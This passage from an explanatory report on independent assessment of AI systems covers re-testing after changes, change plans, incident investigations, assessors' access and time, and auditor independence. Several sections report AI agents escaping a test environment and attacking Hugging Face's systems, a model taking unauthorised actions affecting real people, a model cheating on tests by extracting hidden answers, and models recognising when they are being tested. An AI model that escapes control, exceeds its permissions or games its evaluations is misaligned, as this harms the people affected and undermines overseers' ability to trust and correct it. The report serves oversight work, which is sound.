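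UK AISI described three tiers of testing for frontier models. Light, automated tests ran within a few days, but checking and writing up the results brought the total to one to two weeks. Standard tests, which included some manual work by experts, took one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests took several weeks. A worrying result in one tier would trigger the next. Testing in tiers saves time, but the institute did not know how often a light test would miss a danger that a thorough one would have caught.

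Even if Larch were tested monthly, the tested versions would be in use for only about 46% of the year. The calendar above, with its two extra tests for the new model and the French launch, covers six versions, which are in use for 84 days out of 364, or 23%. Covering the whole year would require testing all 26 versions.

Reviews of risk reports take longer still. METR published its review of automated research at Anthropic on 5 November 2026, but its conclusion concerned the models of 15 July, 113 days earlier. By then METR had published a summary of its pre-release tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. METR carefully worded the conclusion in the past tense, and a reader who changed "were low" to "are low" would be making a claim that METR had not made.

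These percentages are based on the number of versions, not on how much the versions differ. The old result is still a good guide to the agent if Larch's last six releases only corrected spelling, but it became a poor one as soon as any of them replaced the model. The developer therefore needs a way to tell which changes matter.

### Conditions that end a result

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding should come with its assumptions and validity conditions, facts that must stay true for the conclusion to hold. When an important one stops being true, the finding should lapse automatically. For the result that version 3.2 gave way three times in 1,000 conversations, the conditions might be:

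- The agent runs on the same dated version of the underlying model.
- Its instructions differ from the tested ones only in the shop's name, address and opening hours.
- It can look up orders and pay refunds of up to £100, and has no other tools.
- Customers write in English.
- Nobody has published a trick that gets forbidden refunds from similar agents.

A program can check the model version, instructions and tools every hour, but a person has to follow the security news for new attacks. The AI company might also improve its model without telling anyone, so Larch should buy access to a fixed version and ask for a contract that requires notice of any change.

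When a condition fails, Larch should tell shops that the March result no longer covers the agent they are using, and when the next result is due. It need not say that the agent has become worse, because a lapsed result does not establish that.

The result should also have an end date, because nobody can list every relevant condition. For frontier models, that date has to be close. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI, even over months. A three-year certificate may be reasonable for Larch's testing procedures but would be worth little as a statement about what the most capable models can do.

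The results of a document review can also hold only under certain conditions. In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and explained how its two reviews differed. It also promised a new review if later changes to the public version affected its opinion. Without such a promise, a developer could rewrite an argument after the review and keep the reviewer's approval.

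### What to test again after a change

Repeating every test after every change would be safe but too expensive, and people would soon start skipping it. Larch can decide what to repeat in four steps:

1. For each claim about the agent, it writes down which parts of the system the claim depends on.
2. When a part changes, it marks every claim that depends on that part.
3. It repeats the tests behind the marked claims. For the others, it writes down why the change could not have affected them.
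4. It reruns a small sample of the tests it meant to skip, in case the list of dependencies is wrong.

| Change | Larch repeats | Larch keeps |
|---|---|---|
| New underlying model | All tests with conversations, including the order lookups | The test of the £100 cap, which a fixed rule outside the model enforces; the audit of staff access |
| Rewritten instructions | The test of forbidden refunds; a sample of the lookups | The cap test; the audit of staff access |
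| New payment software | The cap test; a sample of complete refunds | The transcripts that show when the agent agrees to a refund |
| French-speaking customers | The test of forbidden refunds, in French | The English results; the cap test |
| A former employee's password still works | The audit of staff access; a comparison of the live instructions with the approved ones | The conversation tests, if the instructions match |

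The written reason in step 3 matters most. "We only changed the tone" is a weak reason, because an agent newly instructed to keep every customer happy may start giving in to angry ones. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known ordinary update with an unexpected effect. OpenAI withdrew it because it had made the model flatter its users.

For frontier models, evidence that a model cannot do something often carries over to weaker models. If the strongest version fails to break into a practice network, a less capable one with the same tools will probably fail too. METR relied on this when it extended its agreement about Claude Opus 4.6 to less capable models. Evidence about how a model tends to behave does not carry over like this. Anthropic ran several models in a simulation of part of one of its incidents. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the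 time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict real behaviour, but a gap this large between neighbouring versions is a good reason to repeat behavioural tests for every new model.

Small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose Larch accepts any update that has at most one more failure than the previous version. After three updates, the agent could go from version 3.2's three failures to six, above the limit of five, even though each update passed. Larch should therefore compare each release with the last version that an outsider fully tested.

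Small risks of a fault also add up over successive releases. If each release independently has a 3% chance of introducing a fault that makes the refund claim false, the chance that at least one of six releases introduces such a fault is 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%. Over a year of 26 releases, it is about 55%. The 3% is invented, but the risk over a year would be considerable with any plausible figure.

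Changes can also interact. One release might let the agent hand out vouchers, and another might let customers exchange them for cash. Each could pass its own test, but together they would let a customer collect far more than £100. A tester would find the problem only by testing the whole agent. It would be sensible for Larch to order a full test after any six small releases, even if none of them seemed to need one.

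### Change plans agreed in advance

So far Larch has decided for itself which changes are small. An outsider can take over part of that decision by approving a list of changes and their tests in advance.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, does this with what it calls a predetermined change control plan. Normally, a manufacturer must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. Congress gave the FDA the power to approve change plans in December 2022, and the agency issued its final guidance for software that uses AI in December 2024. In it, the FDA asks for three parts:

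- **A description of the modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change specifically enough for the FDA to judge it, and explains whether it will happen automatically and whether every device will receive it.
- **A modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it against criteria fixed in advance, release it and inform users.
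- **An impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control. It must also consider how the changes affect one another and what they do all together, which is where vouchers and cash would come up.

A fictional program warns nurses when an adult in intensive care is about to get worse. Its manufacturer plans to retrain it twice a year on records from more hospitals to reduce false alarms. Under the protocol, each new version must catch at least 90% of emergencies in 5,000 records not used for training, give fewer false alarms than the old version, and do no more than two percentage points worse for any age group.

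In spring the retrained program catches 92% of the emergencies, gives 15% fewer false alarms and passes for every age group, so the manufacturer may release it without a new application. In autumn the next version catches only 88%, so the old one stays in use. The following year, the manufacturer wants to offer the program for children. The plan does not cover that, so the ordinary rules for changes apply, and the manufacturer would very probably need to submit a new application. Adding children to the plan would normally need the FDA's approval too.

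The outsider here examines the rule for making changes, and the developer then applies it alone. This saves a great deal of time, but it depends on the developer testing honestly and competently. An assessor who used such a plan for an AI product should rerun a few of the developer's tests each year without announcing which. The method also needs changes that someone can describe in advance and measure with a clear number. It would work for most of Larch's releases but badly for a new frontier model, because the developer often does not know what such a model will be able to do until training has finished.

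The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. These systems need a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A change counts as one if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The system needs the new assessment even if only its present user will go on using it.

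If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider settled in advance and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. For example, if the provider of the ranking software had planned in this way to retrain it every month on new applications, with limits on how much its performance may change, the retraining would not trigger a new assessment. An employer who started using the software to choose whom to dismiss would be changing its purpose. The employer might then have to take on the provider's legal duties, because the Act places them on whoever makes a substantial modification.

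A new conformity assessment is not always external validation, because providers assess their own systems for most high-risk uses on the Act's list, including recruitment. The FDA reviews a change plan before it takes effect, but an EU provider in these fields can write its own plan and judge its changes against it. A buyer who is told that an update was "within the approved plan" should therefore ask whether anyone outside the provider approved that plan.

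### When an incident sets off an investigation

An assessment plan cannot anticipate every failure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A schedule with assessments only before releases would not have covered that model.

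On 28 July, METR published a proposal for outside investigations of such events. METR wanted companies to record incidents and open the most serious ones to a deeper inquiry, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. A full inquiry would take weeks or months, but a narrower one could finish sooner.

OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation the next day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its terms. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The three were to answer seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the models had, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June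 to 13 July, and added a question about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

The agreement did not cover related behaviour during training since May, or the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. It also left out the company's safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned repairs. The investigators did not ask whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. A developer deciding whether to release a related model would want answers to those questions.

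The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in all. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. For the third, OpenAI added a set of 1,196, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the main communication channel. The investigators could then estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on that channel. They expanded and revised their report after each return visit. If they had published after the first two days, they would have had a much weaker basis for describing what the agents did as a group.

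The investigators also spoke with nine researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They could not question the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. Many of the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

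On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and the investigators published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims, so their work should not count as validating that report. Five weeks later, METR's president testified about the incident to a US Senate subcommittee. METR published the testimony as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

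One company's incident can be a reason for others to look at their own records. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its past test runs and find the first three of its four incidents, which it announced on 30 July. By the end of August it was planning a review with METR, and it then signed an agreement with broader terms than OpenAI's:

| | OpenAI incident | Anthropic incidents |
|---|---|---|
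| Scope | Seven questions about one incident, within dates set by OpenAI | Four incidents |
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million entries from the agents' main channel, nine researchers | Transcripts from beyond the time of the incidents; employees may share confidential information |
| Duration | Six days on site within four weeks | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |
| Published | A 91-page report on 26 August 2026 | No report in METR's list of publications as of 23 November 2026, though that list also omits the OpenAI report |

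Anthropic wrote that it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary. Transcripts from outside the incident dates matter most here because they could show whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, which the OpenAI investigation could not address.

Anthropic's account shows why an investigation needs time. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After a longer study it withdrew that view and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Anthropic was right to disclose the incidents quickly, but a first explanation like this should be labelled provisional. The company also concluded that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. An incident should therefore trigger a new assessment and reopen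 any earlier one that relied on those checks.

Assessors can have incidents too. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations during the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October, together with a report by the institute. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. The institute is well placed to study how the model behaved, but someone else should judge whether the test was set up safely, because the institute would otherwise be assessing itself.

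All these investigations depended on the developer's consent. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams objected that, as far as they knew, outsiders had examined the Hugging Face incident only at OpenAI's discretion. They called for a federal body that could demand documents and testimony. Until such a body exists, a developer can at least commit in advance to a named investigator, the events that will trigger an inquiry and the records it will hand over.

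Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting processes do not collect enough information to explain what an agent did, and that details such as users' prompts would help. The transcripts from OpenAI lacked timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. Larch can easily avoid that problem by recording the time, the agent's version and the full conversation for every refund, and keeping those records until after the next January audit.

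## What assessors are allowed to see, and for how long

Assessors of frontier models depend on developers for access to everything from an unreleased model's answers to the notes of the meeting that approved its release. What a developer shows them and how long they have to examine it limit which claims they can check.

### Seven levels of access

The table orders levels of access from what any customer can get to what an employee can get. An assessor needs the access listed in a row to check the claim in that row.

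| Access | What the assessor can do | A claim they can now check |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Use it like any customer | The model on sale refuses to help with a break-in |
| A checkpoint before release | Send requests to a model that nobody can buy yet | The next model refuses as reliably as the current one |
| A version with safeguards off | Ask for forbidden things and get the model's best attempt | The model cannot break into a practice network even when it tries |
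| Visible reasoning | Read what the model wrote before it answered | The model did not write that it had noticed the test |
| Model internals | Examine the weights, the numbers that make up the model, and train it further | A thief with the weights could not remove the model's refusals with a day's extra training |
| Internal documents and staff | Read unpublished results and question the people behind them | The company's public estimate matches its private one |
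| Work inside the company | Look things up without asking for each item, and watch ordinary working days | The records that the company picks out for assessors are typical |

Developers can skip levels of access, for example by showing an assessor internal documents but not the weights. Some cannot offer every level. Larch, for instance, can give assessors access to its instructions, logs and offices, but not to the internals of the underlying model, which belong to the AI company that built it.

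OpenAI gave METR several levels of access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, providing the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its score therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts. An assessor who received only the final answers could have recorded those obtained by cheating as successes.

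Sometimes the developer's own information matters more than the assessor's tests. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran a few tests of its own only to complement this evidence. No outsider could have run 212 benchmarks in the time available, but METR had to trust that Anthropic had reported the scores correctly.

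Readers can easily read too much into an assessment based on limited access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the company's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It added that external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination". But METR (2026), which had tested the model on five tasks, wrote that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

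Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show such differences. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest level, they could rule out any deception by the company that would affect the result. Brundage and colleagues place the best practice as of January 2026 at the first level and consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

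### Why the ordinary interface is not enough

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the best-known argument for deeper access in their 2024 paper *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, a tester can send the model requests and read its answers but cannot look inside it. Casper and colleagues argued that such testers miss rare or hidden failures and often cannot tell why a failure happened.

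Suppose someone has tampered with a model's training so that it misbehaves only when a message contains two particular words in a particular order. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million such pairs, so a tester who tries 1,000 of them at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting the right one. A tester who has the weights can calculate which changes to a message push the model towards the bad answer and follow those, which may still fail but is far better than guessing.

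Testers who have a model's weights can train it a little further to see whether a dangerous ability comes back. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to see documents, code and data as well, because these can reveal problems that no one would think to test for.

The paper came out before developers sold models that reason at length before they answer. Visible reasoning now gives assessors some of the insight that once required access to the weights, at much less risk to the developer. It does not replace that access, because the text can omit what actually led to the model's answer. Many assessors have neither, and Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

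### Theft, leaks and staff time

Developers reply that each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. If someone stole the weights, the developer could not undo the theft. Even access through an interface can reveal what a model can do and when the company plans to release it. Outside testing also takes engineers' time in the busy weeks before a release, because they have to set up systems and answer questions.

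The worry about security is reasonable. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier that year and later probed its publicly accessible systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The theft would have been much more serious if the key had given access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

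Several measures reduce these risks:

- Assessors can study the weights on the developer's own machines, so that no copy leaves the company.
- A key for an unreleased model can work only for named people, on listed computers, until the test ends.
- The developer can show its most sensitive material to only part of the assessor's team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.
- An AI system can summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly.

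Brundage and colleagues suggest the last two. The AI summaries would need checking, especially if the model under assessment writes them. Brundage and colleagues also point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems.

Developers can save staff time by preparing help once and reusing it. OpenAI, for example, gave METR a setup guide written for third-party assessors.

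The risk of theft is a good reason not to send weights to an assessor's office, but a much weaker reason to refuse early access through an interface, even to a version without safeguards, because the weights stay with the developer. Well-protected keys and a confidentiality agreement should usually be enough for that kind of access.

### How long assessors get

Time limits an assessor as much as access does. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected published testing windows up to April 2026 from system cards and assessors' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research. miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers to check the originals. The two windows from September 2026 come from METR's summaries.

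| Model | Assessor | Published window | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks | About 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | Less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | About 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | Eight days from 13 November | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | CAISI | One week | 5 |
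| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | Three working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | Ten business days | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | Ten business days | 10 |

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI considers an assessment period of at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for third-party assessments from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, says that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

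None of the windows in the table reaches 20 days. METR's work on GPT-5 comes closest, at about three quarters of that length. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, but delivered preliminary results after three weeks. UK AISI had three days on Opus 4.6, which is 15% of the 20 days.

The comparison is a little unfair to developers, because both documents allow exceptions and a minor update may need less time than a new kind of model. The table may also be unrepresentative, because miclchen could include only developers that had published how long their outside testers had, and many never have. Other assessors also worked on the autumn releases. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design alongside METR, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on outside tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research.

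More days help an assessor mainly when the first results raise a question that the existing tests cannot answer. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a small set of tests meant to put a quick upper limit on its abilities, including 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did too well for the tests to set that limit, solving some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated before had failed. METR wrote that it would have to develop more hard tasks to find the limit by testing alone. Inventing those tasks, trying them out and fixing their faults is difficult to do in a week.

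### Why Apollo Research gave no verdict on Opus 4.6

Apollo Research similarly ran out of time. It received a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, 24 January 2026, and a second one two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time to test than those dates suggest.

According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in its first tests, but the model often wrote that it thought it was being tested. This ability to recognise a test, called evaluation awareness, makes good behaviour hard to interpret, because the model might act differently when it believes the situation is real. Apollo decided not to give any formal assessment because learning much more would have required new experiments, which it expected to take a significant amount of time.

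Apollo was right to decline to give a verdict. If it had reported finding nothing serious, many readers would have taken this as a clean result from a specialist in scheming, although Apollo did not think the tests could support one. The lack of a verdict is not evidence either way about whether the model was safe. A developer in Anthropic's position has to make its release decision as if Apollo had never tested the model, and should say so in the system card. It could instead delay the release until the experiments are ready, or avoid the problem by giving the assessor a checkpoint several weeks earlier.

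### When the released model is a different one

Earlier access has its own drawback, because the developer may keep training the model after the assessor tests it. In 2025, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and dated its observations 23 September, 47 days before it published them.

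A result from an early checkpoint strictly covers only that checkpoint. If the checkpoint can do something dangerous, the final model probably can too, since further training usually adds ability. The final model may also succeed at dangerous tasks that the checkpoint failed. For behaviour, neither its presence nor its absence in the checkpoint is a good guide to the final model, as the difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 suggests.

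The best arrangement is to do the slow work early and a short check at the end. For example, a test might have 40 hacking tasks, with a threshold of 20 solved. An assessor spends three weeks testing an early checkpoint, which solves 12. A week before release, the assessor gives the final model the ten unsolved tasks the checkpoint came closest to solving. If the final model fails all ten, the earlier result probably still holds. If it solves eight and can still do the original 12, it has reached the threshold, and the developer should hold the release until the assessor has rerun the whole test.

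For this to work, the developer has to tell the assessor what changed between the two versions, including the safeguards. The published report should also identify the tested version. METR did this for Mythos 5.2 by explaining that the snapshot appears as "Model 3 Early" in its longer report on Anthropic.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

That longer report came from the deepest access that a frontier developer is publicly known to have given an outside assessor. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which nobody can establish by testing a single model. Its team was at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. They did the work of roughly two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about 15 employees.

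METR also saw data that developers normally keep secret. A passage from its report, quoted by Mowshowitz, lists measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Bot Mutiny adds figures on staff numbers and AI use. However, Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

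The main public estimate, from METR, uses an index that combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers the uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR made other reasonable choices, the estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR's overall judgement of about two, with a range from 1.3 to 3, covers only well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power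 for training had not caused the acceleration.

Access to internal models mattered here. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models' scores make that reading untenable. An assessor given only early access to the next model would have had one more data point and no way of knowing what Anthropic was already using in-house.

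The public can check much less than METR could. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

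The redactions may be justified, since other developers could use some of this information. But they limit what a reader can learn from the eleven weeks. Someone who doubts the factor of two can examine only the benchmark analysis, which is the less informative part of the evidence, and has to take the rest on trust.

Anthropic also narrowed the work while it was under way. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached a conclusion. Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the allocation of computing power as one of three things the public should be able to track, and says that embedded evaluators will monitor such figures. Until one of them does, the published figures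 on computing power come from Anthropic itself.

### Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators

On 15 October, two weeks before METR finished that assessment, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment. They could use internal tools and systems roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, and the company encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask its examiners to leave.

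The publication terms look better than those of the acceleration assessment. In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Сизов (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it cannot veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. How much readers gain will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets the model design category, which could cover much of what it removed in November.

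Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes what embedded evaluators should be able to do that external ones cannot: observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release, and talk directly to employees. According to the announcement, no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic is also in early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

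OpenAI had not published a plan of its own by 19 October, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported embedding outside auditors. A developer's plan should state which systems and records evaluators may open without asking, how long they may stay, and what happens if the company withdraws access partway through. The developer should also choose evaluators who know how to use the access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports.

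## Who chooses, pays and can overrule the assessor

Even assessors with expert knowledge and full access may soften a report if the developer can end their contract, hire a rival next time or delete damaging findings. Anthropic's conditions for independent evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. An assessor could meet both conditions even if the developer decided what the assessment covered and whether anyone outside the company could read it.

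### Six questions about independence

Suppose Larch has its refund claim checked by Tarn, a fictional testing firm. The arrangement between them protects Tarn's judgement in some ways and not in others:

| Question | Larch and Tarn | Does this protect Tarn's judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor? | An association of online shops picks Tarn from a list of five firms | Yes |
| Who pays? | Larch pays £10,000 before the work starts, whatever the result | Partly, because Larch could stop buying tests after a bad result |
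| Who sets the scope? | Larch limits the test to refunds and leaves out vouchers | No |
| Who can edit or veto the report? | Larch can point out factual errors but cannot stop publication | Yes |
| What other business do they share? | Tarn also protects Larch's computers from hackers, for £60,000 a year | No |
| Do staff move between them? | Nobody on Tarn's team has worked for Larch in the past two years | Yes |

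Larch could truthfully advertise that its customers chose the assessor and that Larch could not suppress the report. But if the report angers Larch, Tarn could lose a contract worth six times the test fee. Even if Tarn tested refunds carefully and honestly, it could also miss customers exchanging vouchers for cash. Counting the good answers would not help a shop owner, because one bad answer can spoil the result. The owner should ask what each "no" might have hidden, and in this case who has tested the vouchers.

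A narrow scope is the easiest problem to overlook because everything in the report can still be accurate. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to define their own measures and criteria rather than confirm an approach the company has already picked. They would still give the company a structured chance to correct factual errors.

METR is also only partly independent. It lists foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no money from frontier AI companies and refuses donations from their employees, but it uses a significant number of free tokens, the units in which developers sell access to their models.

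Personal ties are a bigger problem. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

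Gyges is right that METR has no authority to make Anthropic do anything. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. The personal ties are also a weakness, but METR can still inform the public about Anthropic, and the ties have not kept it from publishing unwelcome findings. In May it called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate, and in November it found it plausible that the company's models had crossed a warning threshold.

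### A trial with 473 factories

The best experimental evidence on auditors' independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays the private firm that measures its pollution.

Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore presumably not taking all the measurements, even though the rules for them looked strict. Team members needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and each team had to renew its certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report.

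Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Of the 473 factories in the study, 240 kept the old system and 233, chosen at random, got the new one. It worked like this:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
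2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the measurements, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

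Near the end of the second year, the engineers also measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 7% of these factories over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% over it. Auditors had reported 73% of the factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

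The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%, leaving roughly 5 or 6 in every 100. Auditors still placed 39% of factories just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the engineers' readings.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that it reported more pollution under the one that gave it no reason to please the factory. The improvement therefore did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

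The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They had good reason to cut pollution, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. If nobody repeats the measurements, for instance, a factory can still bribe a well-paid auditor. If factories choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in work even when someone checks a sample. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year.

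### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. But the trial shows that requiring degrees and certificates and limiting repeat work may achieve little while the client chooses and pays the assessor. Several proposals for AI assessors consist mostly of such rules.

Repeat checks would also work for any AI test with countable results. Suppose Larch's agent gives way 12 times in 1,000 conversations, but Tarn reports 3 failures and hides the other 9. A second firm rereads 200 transcripts chosen at random. Each hidden failure has about an 80% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance of catching at least one is:

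1 − 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.87

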